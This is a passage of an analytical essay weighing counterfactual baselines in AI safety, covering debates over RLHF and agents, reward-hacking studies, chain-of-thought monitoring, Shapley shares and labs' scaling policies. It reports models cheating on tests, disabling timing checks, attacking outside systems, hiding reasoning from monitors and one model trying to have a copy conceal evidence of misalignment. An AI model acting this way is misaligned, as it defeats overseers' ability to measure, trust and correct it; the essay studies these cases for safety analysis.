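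Compared with what developers would otherwise have done, RLHF probably sped up AI by a few days to a few weeks and probably made the first widely used chatbot behave better. Whether the net effect was good depends more on the value of later time than on the number of weeks lost, because most of the lost time comes back if Christiano was right about the overhang. The most useful missing fact is what Google and Microsoft planned to release in early 2023 before they saw ChatGPT. If either was ready to launch a good chatbot trained by imitation, RLHF made almost no difference to the timing, but if both planned to wait for years, Habryka's estimate could even be too low.

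## The dispute over language model agents

Later in 2023, Christiano and Habryka disagreed again, this time about language model agents. Christiano had written a defence of publishing information about what AI models can and can't do. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He wasn't very worried that this information might help people build better agents, because he considered agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Habryka replied that the agents that developers would actually build would be among the hardest AI systems to align.

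### Two kinds of agent

In 2023, a language model agent was usually an ordinary program, known as a scaffold, that called a language model repeatedly. In Auto-GPT, a popular example, the user entered a goal and the program prompted the model to split it into steps. The program then called the model for each step, ran any code or web search specified in the model's output, and put the results into the next prompt. Each call gave the model a small task that a person could understand, and the text passed between calls was readable. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout.

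Developers can instead train an agent end to end. They give a model a whole task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, let it take many steps, and score the final result. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that led to a high score more likely, whether or not a person would approve of them.

An agent trained end to end may run in the same kind of loop as Auto-GPT, so the two can look alike to a user. But in a scaffolded agent like Auto-GPT, people write down the goal and the procedure for pursuing it, and they can read or change both. When an agent is trained end to end, much of the procedure is in the model's parameters, where nobody can easily inspect it.

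### Christiano's argument at equal capability

Christiano asked whether it is safer to reach a given capability with scaffolded agents or with larger models.

Christiano's first premise was that better-designed agents can do the same tasks with weaker models. Chain-of-thought prompting had already let a smaller PaLM model beat a larger one on some mathematics problems. He thought this mattered because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that its developers won't change it. He expected this danger to grow with the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end, so a weaker model inside a scaffold should be less prone to it.

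The second premise was that people can follow what a scaffolded agent does, because the agent splits a complicated task into simpler parts that they understand.

The third concerned reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. A system like Auto-GPT takes steps that a person would rate highly, given the goal. Its developers don't have to define a measurable score for the whole task, so training has not taught it to exploit one. Christiano therefore thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking.

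His last premise was that interfaces designed by people leave less room for deception than ones that emerge from training. If one call makes a plan and another carries it out, the plan has to pass between them as text, where an overseer can stop it. He concluded that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on agents and less on larger models makes AI safer.

The argument has gaps. Hundreds of steps that each look reasonable can add up to something harmful, and a long run produces more text than anyone will read. The argument also depends on the model inside the scaffold. If developers trained it to score highly on whole tasks, it may write steps that look good to a reader while working towards something else.

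Christiano was also ambivalent about speeding up agents. Better agents would attract investment to AI in general and leave less time to prepare, but he tentatively guessed that the net effect was good, partly because he expected to recover half of the lost time. He still strongly discouraged people from working on agents for the sake of safety, since capabilities researchers would look for the same improvements anyway. He thought the replacement share was high, as it had been for chain-of-thought prompting, which several groups seem to have found independently. One more person working on agents would therefore do little good or harm.

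### Habryka's reply

Habryka thought this definition of an agent was too narrow. He said that Auto-GPT did not really work, and that he knew of almost no task where splitting the work among separate model calls did better than a good prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager as an example. It played Minecraft fairly well by writing code, and its developers had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would mostly use reinforcement learning, with a much simpler scaffold.

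He expected that the fastest route to capable agents would be end-to-end training in complicated, game-like environments that teach long-term planning, and that the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align. He suggested that Christiano should say he favoured one particular technology, which splits work into readable pieces, rather than language model agents in general.

Christiano revised his post to make clear that he meant improvements to scaffolds. He expected the gap between answering at once and answering after reasoning or using tools to keep growing. He thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that models trained that way would still reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model calls that each see only their own part would help about as much as chain of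 thought. Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference, and the chain of thought to become a less faithful record of how models reach their answers.

A third participant asked why developers shouldn't rely on chain of thought and decomposition without any reinforcement learning. Christiano doubted this would be competitive and proposed process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer judges whether each action seems sensible and the reward does not depend on what happens next. He accepted that developers might eventually have to reward outcomes too, with care. He and Habryka were both wary of training on outcomes, but Habryka thought it was coming soon.

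### How both could be right

Christiano compares two systems of equal capability, one scaffolded and one larger. Habryka mainly objects that work on agents would lead developers to build something else. This objection can be correct even if scaffolded agents are as safe as Christiano thought.

Suppose that a larger model has a yearly risk of 4.0% on the fictional curve, and an equally capable scaffolded agent has a risk of 2.8%. Suppose also that an equally capable agent trained end to end has a safety multiplier of 1.3, which gives 5.2%. If progress on agents leads to end-to-end training with probability p, and to scaffolded agents otherwise, the expected risk is

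2.8% + p × 2.4%

This is below 4.0% only if p is less than one half. Christiano could be right about the first two numbers and still be wrong about whether progress on agents helps.

But Habryka's objection also depends on better scaffolds having caused the 5.2%. If laboratories were going to train agents end to end regardless of Auto-GPT, better scaffolds did not cause it and may even have delayed it. Another commenter argued similarly that testing a worrying agent in a controlled setting is an improvement if users are about to build it anyway, but is harder to defend if nobody else would have built it for a long time.

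### How developers came to train agents

Developers took the route Habryka expected. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes several open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, that all learned to reason through reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics and coding problems. Some also learned from reward models on a wider range of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that developers of tool-using agents combine human feedback with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, increasingly in very large training runs.

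The jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed that this training made much more than a marginal difference. However, part of that improvement came from the model thinking for longer, which Christiano had expected to help.

Some of his other forecasts were more accurate. Agents still write out steps and use tools made for people. In Thaman's tests, each agent is a single model in a simple loop. It reads the task, then issues commands and reads their output until it finishes or runs out of time. The best models complete almost 90% of the tasks this way, so an elaborate division of labour is often unnecessary, though one might still help on harder work.

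### Reward hacking since 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o3 behaved in tests of programming and AI research. When METR asked it to write fast code, o3 found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so its code appeared to run almost instantly. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function.

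o3 seemed able to recognize that users did not want this. When METR asked it ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. On another task, it planned to exploit the scoring in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions made no difference. METR thought reinforcement learning was a likely cause, since it reinforces whatever scores well, but considered the cheating relatively benign because it was easy to spot.

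To test the link to training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their eight settings included a sales agent that could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. The training raised the rate of exploits in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training involved code. The models also cheated before this training, but some were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may come from greater capability.

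Thaman's benchmark gives a rough way to check this. It counts how often an agent takes a shortcut, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader, and separately records whether the agent's answer was correct. The table groups models that completed similar shares of the tasks. Its last column shows what happened when Thaman made the honest solution harder without adding new ways to cheat.

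| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model, using mainly example answers for V3 and only reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks but exploited flaws about 23 times as often, so capability probably explains little of the difference in exploitation. The comparison is imperfect because the models' training also differed in other ways, and an agent that copies the right answer still counts as completing the task.

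The Claude models show that developers can combine reinforcement learning with other training and get low exploit rates, at least on these tasks. That result may not carry over to harder tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI overview (Rogero, 2026), cites a METR report in which the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Studies disagree about whether more capable models generally cheat more often.

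In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a simpler experiment on the effects of rewarding outcomes. They put models into small text-based grid worlds that keep two scores, one that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect points instead of going round the track. When the researchers trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on such worlds, the score the models received rose but the hidden one stayed the same or fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

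But a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps of the same track and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure, while the version without reasoning scored −9.1. Telling the non-reasoning version to complete laps raised its score only to 22.0. So reasoning training can also help a model work out what a designer wants. Because the prompts in the main test gave no goal, some low scores may reflect confusion more than cheating.

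### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of measuring capability

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make capability itself hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

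| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Other results led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

This means we don't know which control to use in a capability-matched comparison. If we count cheating as success, we would match Sol with a model that can honestly do tasks lasting hundreds of hours. Sol is much weaker than that control, so it would probably look safer than it is. Counting cheating as failure may have the opposite bias, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Researchers could reduce the problem by making the tests harder to exploit. When Thaman did this,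 the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

Christiano's remark about reward hacking now looks wrong for agents trained end to end. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Such attacks are hard to dismiss as minor, and they came when agents were very useful but few people would have said they could replace a person in most jobs. The case of o3 is more debatable, because METR found its cheating fairly harmless.

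However, the remark was about agents that take steps people would approve of, and developers have largely stopped building their most capable agents that way. The remark remains mostly untested for agents that do work that way, and they would probably still be able to exploit a reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a model with fixed parameters can learn to do this while it is running, from feedback in its context. A scaffold that shows a model its score and asks it to try again could cause this without further training.

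### Can people still read the steps?

The evidence on Christiano's second premise is more favourable than Habryka expected. A pilot with OpenAI let METR check o3's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. The text was terse and often ungrammatical, but people and an automated classifier could recognise the cheating in it. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification. One agent reasoned that it was short of time and could make up plausible results. Monitors that read only the reasoning would miss many of the other 28%.

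*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without mentioning them correspondingly more often. METR (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a hint, the text almost always revealed that it had done so. These findings are compatible if models can use simple hints without writing anything down but have to work through complicated ones in text, as Korbak and colleagues argued. Readable reasoning would then be most useful against elaborate plans, which are probably more dangerous.

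This benefit depends on how developers train the model. Rogero cites research in which models learned to hide suspicious reasoning after being penalised for it, but kept cheating. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided such training for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it thought the model's obvious misbehaviour made it more likely that OpenAI would notice something worse. But the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's published summary, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

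### Scaffolded and trained agents on the three baselines

At equal training compute, putting a model in a scaffold makes it more capable and so probably raises risk. If the gain is tenfold, the scaffold would need a safety multiplier below 0.5 to offset the added risk on the fictional curve, and nobody has measured one. End-to-end training looks worse on this comparison because it raises capability and, in most of these tests, also raised the rate of exploits.

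Christiano's claim about scaffolded agents is still plausible when agents of equal capability are compared. The recent studies don't test it, because they compare models with different training in much the same loop. A proper test would compare a weaker model, trained without rewards for outcomes and placed in an elaborate scaffold, with a larger model in a simple loop, on tasks where both succeed equally often. For agents trained end to end, the evidence suggests more reward hacking at a given capability, unless developers add other training that suppresses it. Christiano's argument can't be used to defend agents like o3, but this evidence is no reason to reject it for scaffolded agents.

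On the trajectory-matched comparison, public work on scaffolds in 2023 probably made little difference. The first reasoning models came from training on problems with checkable answers, and laboratories had good reasons to try that with or without Auto-GPT. We would judge the work more harshly if we learned that early scaffolds had persuaded a leading laboratory to start training agents much sooner. End-to-end training probably increased risk until rivals would have adopted it anyway, because developers would otherwise have relied for longer on larger models and better scaffolds. Several well-funded laboratories were working on the same problem, so that period may have lasted only a few months.

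## Consistency, adding up and self-serving baselines

If several laboratories were close to training agents end to end, each can argue that going first made little difference. But if we accept that argument from all of them, we have to conclude that nobody caused the added risk. Such arguments can also mislead because people may use them to excuse a harm but ignore them when claiming a benefit, and because whoever estimates what others would have done often has something to gain from the answer.

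### One alternative for harms and benefits

Suppose a safety team publishes the fictional technique from the worked calculation, which results in a yearly risk of 2.8%. The team says it isn't to blame for the extra capability, because somebody else would soon have supplied it, but takes full credit for the safety benefit. It therefore compares 2.8% with 4.0%, the risk with the extra capability but without the safety benefit. A critic could instead say that developers would have found the safety benefit anyway but not the capability, and compare 2.8% with 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%.

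| What others would have produced anyway | Risk without the technique | Effect of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| The capability only | 4.0% | −1.2 points |
| Both | 2.8% | none |
| Neither | 2.0% | +0.8 points |
| The safety benefit only | 1.4% | +1.4 points |

Any of the four rows could be true. For example, rivals might have reached the same capability with a method that nobody can monitor, in which case the first row would be right. But the team needs evidence that the capability or the safety benefit would have arrived without the other. If the rival who would have supplied the capability was working on the same method, that rival would have supplied the safety benefit too.

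*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* applies the same test to a dispute about research priorities. Some people argue that research on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, makes little difference today because aligned AI systems could do it later. The post points out that several leading alignment researchers, including OpenAI's alignment team, also plan to hand much of alignment research to AI. If future help from AI makes s-risk research less valuable now, it makes alignment research less valuable too. People have good reasons to do some alignment research themselves, such as learning to recognise good work, but those reasons also apply to s-risk research. The post still concludes that alignment research probably makes more difference, but by a smaller margin than people claim.

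The same actions also have to count toward both the benefits and the harms. In a forum discussion about whether safety researchers speed up AI, one participant argued that these researchers are a small part of the capabilities field and a large part of the safety field, so their effect on safety should usually matter more. Another objected that this leaves out the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, where people worried about safety played a large part. Someone who credits the safety community with the research done at those companies also has to count the companies' models.

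### Is inevitable work neutral?

One critic of Christiano's defence of RLHF argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves. He replied to the first that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since plenty of people wanted to do it for other reasons. He thought the main effect of anything in most of science and engineering was to make things happen sooner. He replied to the second that a harm to capabilities still has to be weighed against the benefits.

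This seems right, but it applies to harms as much as to benefits. If RLHF let researchers start sooner on harder problems, it also let companies start sooner on products. Suppose the fictional technique arrives 100 days before a rival would have introduced it, and developers would have kept using existing methods until then. Risk is 0.8 points a year higher for those 100 days, which adds about 0.22 points. We would weigh this against whatever safety researchers learned from having the technique early. "Inevitable" work is neutral only if the delay would have been negligible and others would have done the work in the same way.

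### Speeding up capabilities that help safety research

Some safety researchers want to improve particular AI skills, such as philosophy and reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked, so that AI systems can help with alignment. A critic on LessWrong argued against this in 2026, first because the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. Gains in one skill also spread to others. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless prompting trick before it led to reasoning models.

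The critic's second reason is that faster progress hurts projects that need calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or building technology to verify how others use compute. The third is that a lack of trust, rather than a lack of skill, may be what stops people from handing alignment research to AI, since current models can still be sycophantic or dishonest.

Supporters sometimes reply that a small project is unlikely to advance the frontier, because companies are spending billions and have already found the easy improvements. The critic thinks this is hard to reconcile with supporters' other beliefs that the work is very tractable and that it overlaps with general capability. If easy gains remain in a skill that AI research also depends on, some easy gains remain in AI research.

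The charge is fair, though supporters can avoid it by estimating the size of the overlap. They might say that a project would speed up alignment research by 10% and AI progress in general by 0.1%. People can dispute these figures, but giving them means admitting that the project advances the frontier a little.

The critic must be consistent too. The critic expects that companies will probably fix these weaknesses by the time it matters most. If so, the project only brings the improvement forward, which limits both the harm and the benefit. To show that the harm is larger, the critic has to show that the lost time matters more to campaigners and engineers than the better models do to alignment researchers. The argument about trust supports this, because a skilled model that nobody trusts saves alignment researchers less work. The critic claims only that other work looks equally promising and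 less risky, not that such projects are sure to do harm on balance.

### Why separate effects don't add up

Suppose three laboratories are ready to introduce the fictional technique, and yearly risk rises from 2.0% to 2.8% as soon as any of them does. If one holds back, the other two go ahead and risk is still 2.8%, so each laboratory's individual effect is zero. The individual effects therefore add up to zero, even though the three laboratories together raise risk by 0.8 percentage points.

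Individual effects can also add up to more than the total change. In the 2023 discussion of RLHF, one participant complained that the claimed effects would add up to far more than the total. Another replied that this isn't always a mistake. If two founders start a company and neither would have done it without the other, each founder's individual effect is the whole company, so the two effects add up to twice the total. The extra investment in AI might likewise have required both OpenAI's early work on RLHF and leaders at Google who were willing to respond, in which case removing either would have removed all of the extra investment.

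The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint effect into shares that add up to the total. To calculate it, we imagine the participants joining one at a time, record how much each adds, and average over every possible order. Three laboratories can join in six orders. In each order, the first laboratory adds 0.8 points and the other two add nothing. Each laboratory comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27 points. In the second row of the table, two laboratories are both necessary, perhaps because one has the training method and the other has the only suitable model.

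| Situation | Individual effect of each | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Two laboratories, both are needed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A Shapley share depends on who counts as a participant. If a fourth laboratory were also ready, each share in the first row would fall to 0.2, even though the first three had done nothing differently. A share also doesn't measure how much risk would fall if one laboratory held back. If the others needed four more months, holding back would cut the year's risk by a third of 0.8 points, or about 0.27, which matches the share only by coincidence. If they needed two more months, the reduction would be about 0.13, but the share would still be 0.27.

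### Which effect suits which decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference. To avoid blaming everybody, he limited the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the first row of the table, that group is all three laboratories, and it would not include a fourth that couldn't have introduced the technique.

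Parfit also showed that shares can be a bad guide to action. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you count your share of each rescue, you should stay, because your share of the miners is 25 people, which is more than ten. But if you leave, 110 people survive instead of 100.

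So a laboratory that can't influence the others should look at its individual effect when deciding whether to release a technique. Governments considering a rule for all three laboratories, or the laboratories negotiating an agreement, should look at the joint effect of 0.8 points. Shapley shares are better suited to dividing things afterwards, such as legal liability, the cost of a safety programme or credit for a discovery.

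Nearly all laboratories have some influence on others. If holding back gave even a 10% chance that the other two would follow, releasing the technique would have an individual effect of 0.08 points instead of zero. People who care only about outcomes may still doubt Parfit's verdict on the two gunmen, since neither could have saved the man by refusing to shoot. Even if they are right, a laboratory with no individual effect has no excuse for refusing an agreement that would bind all three.

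### What happened with carbon offsets

Carbon offsets show what happens when people are paid according to a baseline. A project protects a forest and sells credits for the deforestation it prevented. Nobody can observe how much deforestation would have happened without the project, so developers estimated it beforehand, using methods approved by a certifier. If a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares and 800 are lost, the project can claim credit for 200, even if it saved only 50 because 850 would have been lost without it.

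West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 projects in six countries. They compared each project with a synthetic control, a combination of similar unprotected areas weighted to resemble the project area before it was protected. Later deforestation in the control estimates what would have happened without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. They attributed the gap to the difference between the predicted baselines and the deforestation in the controls. *Forest carbon offsets are failing* (Jones and Lewis, 2023), a commentary published alongside the study, also concludes that projects had overestimated their emission reductions.

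Verra, the largest certifier, questioned the study's method, according to the campaign group Third World Network. It also disputed a newspaper report, based on an earlier version of the study, that many offsets were "worthless", but accepted that there was room for improvement. In November 2023 it published new rules under which Verra itself leads the setting of baselines. The synthetic controls are estimates too, and would be wrong if the control areas faced different pressures from the projects, but they have the advantage that researchers can see what happened in the control areas.

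Honest errors can produce the same pattern if people act only on the favourable ones, so we can't infer from these results that developers were dishonest. Suppose the true replacement share for our fictional technique is 0.4, and its substitute has no safety benefit. Three laboratories honestly estimate the share at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The break-even share is about 0.485, so only the third laboratory releases the technique. It expects to lower risk by about 0.23 points but raises it by about 0.16, because its estimate is too high even though the three estimates are correct on average.

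The choice of baseline can serve critics as well. Someone who already wants AI development to slow down may prefer a compute-matched comparison because it attributes the whole capability gain to the technique. The incentive is stronger with carbon credits, where a project developer's income rises directly with the baseline. An AI company has a similar incentive when it decides whether a profitable release is safe enough.

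### Precautions that depend on rivals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, which implied pausing if it couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

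The policy also lets Anthropic argue that its marginal risk is relatively low, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is a trajectory-matched comparison in which the substitute is a rival's model. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

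Three further commitments depend on competitors' position:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
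| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead with weak precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against theft by the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's argument that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

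Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a unilateral pause in today's political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He expects some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity. He also thought the old commitments distorted the company's judgement, since admitting a model was dangerous could have triggered years of delay. But he does not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looks possible, and he says a unilateral pause could still be right in some circumstances.

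In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Williams and Freund largely accept the reasoning about collective action. They also note that the old commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict future precautions, which it could relax if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker precautions and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

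The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy left the strict precautions in place when evidence was missing, while under the new one the commitments to delay don't apply without evidence. Two policies with the same conditions can therefore lead to different decisions if they assign the burden of proof differently.

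In April, Anthropic revised this wording to make explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, according to its policy page (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover. These changes make it harder to read the policy as permission to keep going, but they don't commit Anthropic to stopping.

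### How baselines can worsen together

A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected to dividing developers into cautious and incautious ones. The commenter argued that people judge caution by what a company does, and that it isn't a fixed trait. If a careful company keeps up with a reckless one by moving just as fast, people have little reason to keep calling it careful.

Suppose two companies are each willing to release a system up to 10% riskier than the other's latest, and each release goes to that limit. If the first system has a yearly risk of 2.0%, the next has 2.2% and the one after that 2.42%. After eight such steps the risk is about 4.3%, more than double where it started, even though each release looked like a small addition to the risk that already existed.

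Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted a rule this loose. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents the spiral, because two companies can't each have more protective safeguards than the other.

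But it doesn't prevent safeguards from falling towards the level of the worst developer. Suppose four companies follow OpenAI's rule and a fifth removes most of its safeguards. Each of the four may correctly find that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, because criminals can already use the fifth company's model. If all four relax them, though, the fifth can no longer undo the damage by restoring its own. Together, the four small changes make a temporary problem hard to reverse.

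Anthropic's promise to publish its view of absolute risk helps readers see the joint problem that a marginal comparison would hide, because the promise applies even when the company thinks its own contribution is small. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They also note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any of its existing precautions.

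### Keeping the baseline honest

One safeguard is to fix the baseline in advance, ideally before work on a technique starts. This would make it harder for a laboratory to claim, once a profitable model was ready, that rivals had been about to release something similar. But developers of the carbon projects also fixed their baselines in advance, and many were still far too generous. Forecasts of what rivals will do therefore also need checking afterwards against what they actually did.

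Having someone else set the baseline would help more. An auditor with access to several laboratories could see how close each one was to a technique, which the laboratories can't see about one another, and could estimate the joint effect of their plans. The auditor's pay must not depend on the verdict, since a certifier who earns more by approving more credits has much the same incentive as the developer. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but it requires a review only for very capable models whose published risk reports leave out important information. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review. The reviewers examine the company's reasoning and may publicly disagree with its baseline, but they don't choose it.

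A developer that controls the baseline can still publish the break-even replacement share, which is 48.5% for the fictional technique if the substitute has no safety benefit. Outsiders who think 30% is more realistic can then see that they should oppose the release, without needing the company's confidential forecasts. The developer also has to publish the assumptions behind the break-even share, because it could lower that share to 26% just by claiming a safety multiplier of 0.6 instead of 0.7.
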